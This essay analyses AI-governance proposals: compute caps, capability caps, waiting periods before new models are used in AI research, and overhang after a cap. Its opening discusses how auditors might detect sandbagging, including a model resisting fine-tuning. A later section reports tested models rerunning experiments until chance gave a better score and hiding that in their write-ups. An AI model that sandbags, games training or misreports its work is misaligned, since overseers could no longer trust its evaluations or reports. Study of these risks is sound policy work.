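AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks and by having AI systems review all of the company's research for signs that it had trained a model to underperform.

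The experiments support using fine-tuning when auditors have correct examples of the task they care about. In AISI's game, the examples came from Claude, which was stronger than the models under test. Auditors testing the world's strongest model would have no stronger model to produce examples. They could pay human experts to write some, or use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can score, such as making a program run faster. Much of AI research is more open-ended than that, and neither Greenblatt's team nor AISI tested such open-ended tasks.

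A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might also resist the training. It could avoid correct answers so consistently that reinforcement learning had nothing to reward, or it could do well during training and badly afterwards. Taylor and colleagues raised both possibilities but did not test them. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test models whose developers had deliberately made them hard to fine-tune.

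Reviewing a company's research would probably help against a dishonest developer. Training a model to underperform takes data, code and time on chips, and the job log that Larsen and Dean propose would record all three. AISI's game did not test such a review, because its rules kept the training records from the second team. The AI reviewers in the game made serious mistakes, but they were reading test answers, and sabotage may be easier to spot in training code. A review would find nothing if the company had not prepared its model for the test, or if the model had started to sandbag without anyone training it to.

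Together, the two checks would make it risky for a company to hide a large amount of ability, as long as auditors had the model's weights, chose the tasks and had enough time. They would protect less against a model that sandbags on its own, because only fine-tuning could reveal the missing ability. A cap would not require auditors to prove sandbagging, because the law could apply the limit to the score after fine-tuning. Officials would then have to fine-tune each year's models in the same way, and they couldn't compare the results directly with published scores for models not fine-tuned for the test.

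## Would keeping new models out of AI research slow growth?

The last candidate for a cap is a limit on use, meant to slow recursive self-improvement. A company could train any model on any number of chips, but it could not use its newest models to develop their successors. To check compliance with the simplest version of this rule, an auditor would need to know when a model finished training and what the company has used it for since, but would not need test scores.

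### A spectrum with no natural break

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum, in a passage that Lifland quotes in full. He complains that people treat it as something that either happens or doesn't. At one end, Anthropic and other companies have for years used models to make their chips do arithmetic more efficiently and to write code that filters training data. At the other end, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, with no person intervening or understanding the process. He thinks that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should try it.

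There is no obvious place to draw a line between the two ends. Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than 60 tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Even with these ratings, it is hard to tell how close a company is to full automation. Suppose there are 60 equally important tasks, and one company has a rating of 4 on all of them, so people still do part of every task. Another company has a rating of 5 on 48 tasks and 0 on the other 12, so AI does four fifths of the work alone. Both companies average 4, and it isn't clear which a law should stop first.

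The think tank IFP would restrict only the automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks, but it doesn't specify which ones those are. A rule might, for example, cover research above a certain speed or research on particular kinds of ability. Experts with inside access can also disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold that it set itself. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

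A waiting period avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on how much of the research AI does. A company may automate as much of its research as it can, as long as it uses models that have completed the wait.

### Waits, lags and ceilings

Amodei proposes that companies initially wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own new models, and the period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

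AI Futures Project's rule that models used for AI research must be at least nine months old works the same way but is much stricter. If it also covered models already in use, a company would have to go back to older ones on the day the rule took effect. Amodei's version holds back only models that the company hasn't finished.

A capability ceiling, or freeze, restricts models by capability instead of age. Companies could use a model for research only if it scored below a certain value on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The government might raise the ceiling over time or, at the extreme, keep all AI out of AI research. Because a ceiling depends on test scores, it has the same problems with saturation, elicitation and sandbagging as a cap on measured capability.

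Two further proposals would tie the wait to testing or public release. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies use a new model internally only for safety testing during the wait, which would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that a company offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Patel's rule would also prevent a model too dangerous to release from ever being used for AI research.

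### What a wait does to the pace of research

Suppose every new model takes six months of research at the starting speed, and each model makes research 50% faster once the company can use it. The first model arrives at month 6. Research then runs at 1.5 times the starting speed, so the second model takes four months and arrives at month 10. The third takes 2.7 months and arrives at month 12.7.

With a three-month wait, the first model still arrives at month 6, but research continues at the old speed until month 9. By then, half the work on the second model is done, and the other half takes two months at the higher speed. The second model arrives at month 11, a month late. The third arrives at month 14.7, two months late.

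The table continues the example to the sixth model. It also shows a nine-month lag and a ceiling that lets the company use the first new model but nothing better. All figures are months from the start.

| Model | No rule | Three-month wait | Nine-month lag | Ceiling at first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 14.7 | 17.0 | 14.0 |
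| 4 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 21.0 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 19.2 | 23.7 | 22.0 |
| 6 | 16.4 | 20.8 | 26.2 | 26.0 |

A wait costs less than its own length per generation because research doesn't stop. The company only loses the extra speed that the new model would have given it. If a new model multiplies the speed of research by *g*, a wait of length *w* delays the next model by

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

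With *w* = 3 and *g* = 1.5, that is one month per generation. The formula holds as long as each wait ends before the next model arrives. In the example, this stops being true after the third model, so the company sometimes has to work with a model two generations old.

The delays add up, so by the fifth model the total delay is longer than the wait itself. Without a rule, each gap between models in this example is a third shorter than the one before, and the number of models becomes infinite by month 18. Real research would run into other limits long before that, such as a shortage of chips or good ideas. With a three-month wait, research in any three-month period can use only models that the company had finished before the period began, so models finished during the period can't speed up research within it. Amodei compares the wait to the part of a nuclear reactor that absorbs neutrons,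 calling it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

A ceiling prevents the runaway more completely, since the speed of research never rises above the level the permitted model allows. Up to the fifth model, the nine-month lag delays progress more than the ceiling does. After the sixth, the ceiling delays it more, because better models keep entering research under the lag. The seventh model arrives at month 28 with the lag and at month 30 with the ceiling.

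### How much time would the proposed waits gain?

Lifland used the AI Futures Model, mentioned earlier for compute caps, to estimate the effect of both waits (first two rows of the table). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the same group's latest model and looked at a later milestone, superintelligence (last row).

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
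|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

As in the example, the delay grows with each milestone and eventually becomes longer than the wait. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one, and that this keeps the delay from being longer.

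The estimates agree fairly well, but they don't confirm each other because they come from the same model of AI progress. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In practice, companies might be able to use many improvements immediately.

On these estimates, the wait Amodei proposes would gain a few months at most, well short of the extra year or two he hopes for. Gould and Bostock make this criticism without taking a position on whether a year or two would be enough. Lifland still calls the proposal helpful and recommends a longer wait. He considers even the 14-day experiment worthwhile, partly as practice. It would gain much more time than the two or three days his model estimates for Anthropic's delayed training run.

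If the delay kept growing at the rate it did between a 14-day wait and a 60-day one, postponing superintelligence by a year would take a wait of about six months. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, but it suggests why AI Futures Project started from nine months.

### How much does AI speed up AI research today?

The result in the example depends most on *g*. If each new model made research only 10% faster, a three-month wait would delay the third model by about two weeks. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be three months. So the case for a waiting period depends on how much AI contributes to AI research, now and in the next few generations of models.

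The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

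That conclusion rests largely on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

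METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

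Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. IFP adds that Epoch's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. The acceleration could be real but hard to see from outside, since METR also studied unreleased models. But a law based on the 80% figure would rely on a guess about a number that is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

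### Is it the models or the chips?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes AI's share. Researchers come up with ideas and write code to test them, and research compute runs the tests. Each is useful only as far as the other keeps up. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

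$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Labour includes the work of both people and AI. If AI doubled a company's research labour and the company bought no more chips, software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast (2<sup>0.55</sup>). If research compute doubled too, progress would be twice as fast. A company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy more chips for them, so Tadepalli expects labour and compute to have risen together. When this growth in compute is counted, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Tadepalli says the result doesn't depend on this particular formula.

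Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for judging a waiting period, because a wait takes away the newest model but leaves the company all its chips. Still, one could reasonably object that AI was indirectly responsible for the effect of Anthropic's extra chips too, if the company bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on AI's share. Suppose Anthropic's pace doubled in a year. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it raised the pace from 1.2 to 2 times the old level, or by about two thirds. If AI accounts for half, it raised the pace from 1.5 to 2 times the old level, or by a third. If AI's contribution grows evenly and continues to do so, a wait of 14 days, 90 days or nine months sets it back to where it stood that much earlier.

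| Rule | Loss of pace if AI's share is 80% | Loss of pace if AI's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2% | 1% |
| 90-day wait | 12% | 7% |
| Nine-month lag | 32% | 19% |

At present, a 90-day wait would set a company like Anthropic back by between three and a half and six weeks of progress a year. These figures leave out the effect of slower research on later models, which would make the loss larger over several generations. They would also rise if AI's contribution began to grow faster. AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage of the rule, because it would slow progress most if AI research took off quickly, which is also when the danger would be greatest. People who doubt that a take-off is coming have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to slow progress very little.

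### Can AI invent a training method?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could carry out a research project alone, rather than just make human researchers faster. They asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a technique for the later stages of training, and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret them.

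Neither came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for the extra time, the figure was 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Researchers therefore had to check everything by hand, which reduces the time such agents save.

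The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, which made the task much easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Even models that could recall the method fell short of the original result, so implementing ideas seems to be a bottleneck as well as coming up with them.

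*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. IFP describes a more favourable case, in which Anthropic set its models an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar amount of time.

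These are small tests, and Owen and Bye's covers a single invention. They are compatible with METR's findings, because a company can speed up a great deal when AI writes its code, even if people still choose the ideas and check the results. The amount a waiting period would slow a company today is therefore a poor guide to how much it would slow one later. If the next models could run projects like SDPO from start to finish, *g* might jump, and the same 90 days would slow a company far more.

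### Deciding what counts as AI research

Under any of these rules, auditors have to decide whether each use of a model helps AI research. AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. Many cases are easy to judge, such as an agent that launches training experiments. In Larsen and Dean's proposed job log, each entry for internal use of a model would refer to any research jobs the model started.

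Indirect help is harder to judge. If an employee asks a new model to explain a statistical method and then uses the method in an experiment, the log records only a conversation. A company could also have the new model write training data for an older one, then use the improved older model for research. To cover the second case, Lifland and Romeo Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, suggest that the rule could require research models to be no more capable than those the company had trained a set time ago, instead of requiring the models themselves to be that old. But auditors would then have to measure capability after all.

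Companies could also get around the rule by using each other's models. If a company releases a model to the public during the wait, as Patel wants, its competitors could use it for their own research the same day, unless the law also covered models that a company buys access to. Lifland and Dean distinguish lags that apply only inside the company from uniform lags, which also delay release to customers. A uniform lag would close this loophole, but customers would have to wait for every new model.

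AI Futures Project prefers the version in which the public gets a model before the company uses it for AI research, because governments and businesses can then adapt to the model before it speeds up research. Otherwise, a model might help design the next one before anyone outside the company has used it. This order would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor.

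As with a compute cap, there is a question of which safety work to exempt. A rule without exemptions would force safety researchers to use old models to study new ones. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. As a compromise, it suggests that companies could do exempt safety research only with computing whose results they have to publish. annawang would exempt only safety testing during the wait. In an emergency, an auditor could allow early use of one named model to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model that only the new one can counter.

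### When does a model become a new model?

The developer of a modern model saves many checkpoints, copies of the model's weights at different points in training, and may keep training it after staff have begun to use it, so the model has no single completion date. annawang would therefore apply the waiting period to each checkpoint. The developer would send an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights, and could not use that checkpoint until the period had passed.

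The company could keep training the same weights during the wait, because that wouldn't count as internal use. annawang rejects a stricter version that would also block further training, partly because it would encourage companies to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Under the milder version, a company could still use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable during its wait without using it for research in the legal sense. Each improved checkpoint would then need its own wait before staff could use it.

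Applying the wait to every minor update would be a nuisance, so both Amodei and annawang limit it to models that are significantly or substantially more capable. If the law compared each update with the one before, a company could avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, so annawang would compare each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait. annawang would also set an absolute minimum level of capability, so that harmless models stayed exempt, and penalize companies that wrongly claimed a model wasn't covered.

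Even with that comparison, the threshold for a substantial gain can leave the rule with no effect. At the current pace on Epoch's index, models improve by 3.5 points in 90 days. Suppose the law counts a gain of four points as substantial, and a company files a slightly better checkpoint every week. Its newest checkpoint would always be less than four points ahead of one that had already waited 90 days, so the company could use it at once.

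The threshold therefore has to be smaller than normal growth during the wait, which is only half a point for a 14-day wait. But comparisons between models can be off by about two points, so no test could reliably enforce a threshold that small. Large new training runs would still trigger the rule because they bring bigger jumps, but gradual improvements would mostly escape it unless every update had to wait, as Lifland's estimates assume.

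The effect of a waiting period also depends on when it starts. If it started at the first checkpoint of a new model, it could end before training did. If it started at the final checkpoint, the company could use the wait to run any safety tests it normally ran before internal use. A 14-day rule would then add only four days for a company that already tests its models for ten days.

### A waiting period or a compute cap?

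Larsen and Dean expect a 15% compute cap to gain a year. On the estimates above, a 60-to-90-day wait gains less than half of that, though a longer wait might match it. The two rules also slow different parts of the process. A compute cap cuts experiments and training at once, while a waiting period matters more as models take over more of the research.

Because of this difference in timing, a waiting period puts more of the extra time at high levels of capability, where AI Futures Project prefers it. But it would do less to delay when models reach those levels. If China caught up within about a year, much of the benefit of a short wait might come too late.

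Lifland and Dean slightly prefer compute caps but say they may well change their minds. They wrote the comparison in response to Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who prefers blocking the internal use of new models to moving computing away from research. Hubinger mostly has in mind a system in which the decision to block a model depends on an assessment of its risks, while Lifland and Dean compare the two rules on their own. They would support either rule if it were much easier to get adopted than the other.

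Tadepalli's analysis supports the compute cap. If growth in research compute explains more than half of Anthropic's acceleration, a waiting period alone would miss the larger cause. METR's estimate supports the waiting period, and more strongly if AI's share keeps rising. Using both rules would reduce the harm from being wrong about which cause is larger. Each would also limit something the other doesn't, since a company under only a compute cap could still use ever better models on its remaining chips, while a company under only a waiting period could still buy as many chips as it can afford.

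Lifland thinks a waiting period, like a cap, needs verified compute disclosures, so a government that built an auditing system for one rule could reuse much of it for the other. Larsen and Dean's job log records the information needed for both a cap (how much computing goes into research) and a waiting period (which model each internal job used).

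## What builds up while a cap is in force?

A company under a cap usually keeps the resources that the cap stops it from using. Under Larsen and Dean's proposed compute cap, for example, a company moves chips from capability research to customers and safety work, and could move them back when the cap ended. Overhang is the capability that a company could quickly gain from such reserves. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. If the law allows training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP and a company could carry out one of 10²⁷, the overhang is one order of magnitude.

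### Chips, methods, data and models

What builds up depends on the quantity that the cap limits.

| Reserve | Cap on training compute | Cap on research compute | Cap on test scores | Waiting period before use in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Untried methods | Partly | Slowly | Yes | Hardly |
| Stored training data | Yes | Slowly | Yes | Hardly |
| Stronger models kept inside | Hardly | Hardly | Only if the cap ignores unreleased models | Yes |

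A limit on single training runs doesn't stop a company from buying chips. If the largest run it could afford grows fourfold a year, and the limit stays fixed at the starting size, after two years the company could afford a run 16 times the limit. If a cap cuts research from 66% to 15% of a company's computing, the company could increase its research computing 4.4-fold on the day the cap ends, even without new chips. A waiting period leaves all the chips in use.

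Whether new methods build up depends on whether the company can use them under the cap. Under a FLOP limit, it can apply most of them immediately in runs of the permitted size, so only those that need a larger run build up. Under a limit on scores or perplexity, a better method might push the model over the limit, so the company would have to leave it unused. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise this problem with Pachocki's proposal in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Unused methods could also speed up another developer if they leaked or spies stole them. The three would still support the proposal, but would like it much more if it also restricted research into pretraining methods.

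A company can cheaply store customers' conversations, records of its agents' work, and problems that its models have written and solved. Larsen and Dean count generating training data as capability research, so their cap would slow this buildup. But the cap also shifts computing power to serving customers, which would give the company more conversations to keep. An auditor might struggle to classify logs that nobody had trained on yet.

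Finished models accumulate during a waiting period. If models keep improving at the current rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, ending a nine-month waiting period would immediately improve the best model available for research by about ten points. Under any of these caps, people can also find better ways to use the models they already have.

### Six weeks or three days

A company can continue smaller-scale research while it delays a pretraining run, as Anthropic did. In November, Amodei announced that the company's next run would start in January, at least six weeks late, so that it could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress fell short by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

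Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that pauses gives up much of its lead. Lifland instead estimates how long the pause delays dangerous capabilities, and his median is only two to three days.

A rough calculation shows how weeks can shrink to days. Suppose the run would have taken 12 weeks, with the methods and chips fixed at the start. If software efficiency triples each year and the company's computing power doubles every six months, then after six weeks its methods are 1.14 times as efficient and it has 1.17 times as much computing power. Training the same model now takes

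$$\frac{12}{1.14 \times 1.17} \approx 9 \text{ weeks}$$

The model is therefore three weeks late instead of six. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the model would be less than two weeks late.

Research loses less than those three weeks. If the new model would make research 10% faster, the formula for waiting periods gives a loss of 21 × (1 − 1/1.1), or about two days. For a 50% speedup, the loss is a week. The chips reserved for the run can also do other work in the meantime, such as experiments or reinforcement learning on an existing model.

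This is much simpler than the AI Futures Model behind Lifland's estimate, and it assumes that dangerous capabilities first appear in a later model. If they appeared in the delayed model itself, they would arrive the full three weeks late.

Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The estimate also covers only the paused run. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and other projects. This move could slow capability research in ways that postponing one run doesn't.

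A longer delay would be harder to make up. In the same example, a six-month delay would shorten the run from 12 weeks to about three and a half, so the company would recover only a third of the lost time, compared with half for the six-week delay. The company might instead use its better methods and extra chips to train a stronger model rather than finish the planned one sooner.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay is a real sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover. An audited job log like the one Larsen and Dean propose could help settle the question.

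### Would the lost progress come back?

The standard objection to a temporary cap is that it only postpones a jump in capability. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes how chips get cheaper and methods improve while a cap holds back training. Both make a large training run more rewarding, so companies can also raise more money for one. When the cap ends, capability grows faster than it would have without one, but doesn't fully return to its old path.

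Calero worries most about when the jump happens. Safety work is most useful in what he calls a critical window, when models are close to being dangerous and researchers can study the problem directly. If a six-month pause ends before that window and the fast growth falls inside it, people have less time in the window than they would have had without the pause.

AI Impacts finds that the argument depends on two conditions. First, developers must suddenly escape the cap, for example because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival's progress alarms the government into repealing it. If the cap lasts, it doesn't matter what developers could do without it. Second, they must be able to make up the lost progress quickly.

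There are good reasons to doubt that catching up would be quick. A company would probably do better at a 10²⁸ FLOP training run if it had learned from the mistakes of a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. Stronger models also bring in revenue, investors and staff, and help with research, so a company that went two years without them would miss some of the resulting progress. Companies would also still need to run the experiments that a research cap had prevented, even though growth partly recovers while such a cap is in force.

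Large runs also take time to prepare. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing adds a year to the time needed to build it. This would slow a company less if it already owned the chips. Epoch notes that a company can keep enlarging its training runs for a while by giving them a bigger share of its computing, and a company coming out of a cap might have a lot of computing to reassign.

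A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that a cap could leave AI more capable in the end. Developers short of compute might look harder for efficient methods, and some of those methods might also work in larger training runs once the cap ended.

There is little historical evidence that progress jumps after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress and finds only one case in which outside events caused a pause and faster growth followed. The land speed record stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers continued to develop jet engines for aircraft. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. The record then rose rapidly for two years, but it did not quite reach the old trend before progress stalled again.

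The study gives several possible reasons. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that a ban has made unattractive. Suppliers improve their products more slowly after losing a major customer. That last reason applies less to a cap on research compute, because AI companies would still want chips to serve the public.

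The lack of examples is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests, because outside events have rarely paused a technology. In the comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, one reader proposed the US Navy, which built few large warships under the interwar naval treaties and then expanded greatly during the war. The study's author found the tonnage data too unreliable to use. In any case, the size of a navy depends more on whether a country expects a war than on what its shipyards have learned.

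*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) opposes a pause, arguing that it would probably bring an "AI winter" because AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If this forecast of a winter is right, the danger of a sudden catch-up is small. A pause could cause a winter or a sudden catch-up, but it is unlikely to cause both.

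### Raising the limit in steps

A government can end a cap gradually by raising the limit in steps. Suppose the law has held training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for two years, while the largest affordable run has grown fourfold a year to 1.6 × 10²⁷. If the government removed the limit all at once, the next run could be 16 times as large. If the limit instead doubles every three months, it takes two years to catch up with what companies can afford. Training compute would still grow 16-fold a year during that time, twice its normal rate on a logarithmic scale, so a government that wanted slower growth would need smaller steps.

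Keeping the limit in place long enough is difficult. Calero notes that a larger overhang makes a cap harder to enforce, because reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper and a company that breaks the rule gains more. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can reach a fixed level of capability with a 27th of the compute after three years. If efficiency rises tenfold every year, a thousandth is enough. The limit would then have to cover far more developers than it did at the start.

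A cap can still be useful even if a sudden jump follows. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained earlier.

### Models the public can't use

A limit on public releases builds up a different kind of overhang, because companies can keep developing their models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Unreleased models were also behind the attack on Hugging Face.

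Many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release these models, and staff are debating whether to use future ones only internally. That would protect the public from misuse by criminals, but the models could still help build their successors. A company could even use the chips that would have served a new model's customers for research instead. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

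Holding models back also makes progress hard to see from outside. If *r* is the yearly growth in capability inside a company and *L* is the time between finishing a model and releasing it, in years, then released models appear to improve at a rate of

$$r\left(1 - \frac{dL}{dt}\right)$$

Public models improve at the same rate as internal ones when the time to release stays constant, but growth seems to slow when that time lengthens. The table assumes that internal models gain a steady 14 index points a year.

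| Time from finished model to release | Points that released models gain in that year |
|---|---|
| Stays at 3 months | 14 |
| Rises from 3 to 9 months | 7 |
| Rises from 3 to 15 months | 0 |
| Falls from 9 to 3 months | 21 |

Developers have already delayed model releases by several months. A commenter on *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* estimates that OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after pretraining ended, and that the delay for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was between two and nine months. The commenter adds that a constant delay hides a bigger gap when progress speeds up. If capability grows 14 points a year, a model held for six months is seven points ahead of its public counterpart when it is finished. At 28 points a year, the gap is 14 points, and the public sees no sign of the faster pace for the first six months.

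Anyone who judged a cap by released models could therefore mistake a pause in launches for a slowdown in development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already paused some launches as a voluntary safety measure. Its public models may barely improve for months while its internal ones advance, and the public models may then appear to leap ahead when launches resume. To measure the pace of development, an auditor would have to test unreleased models too and date each model from the end of its training.
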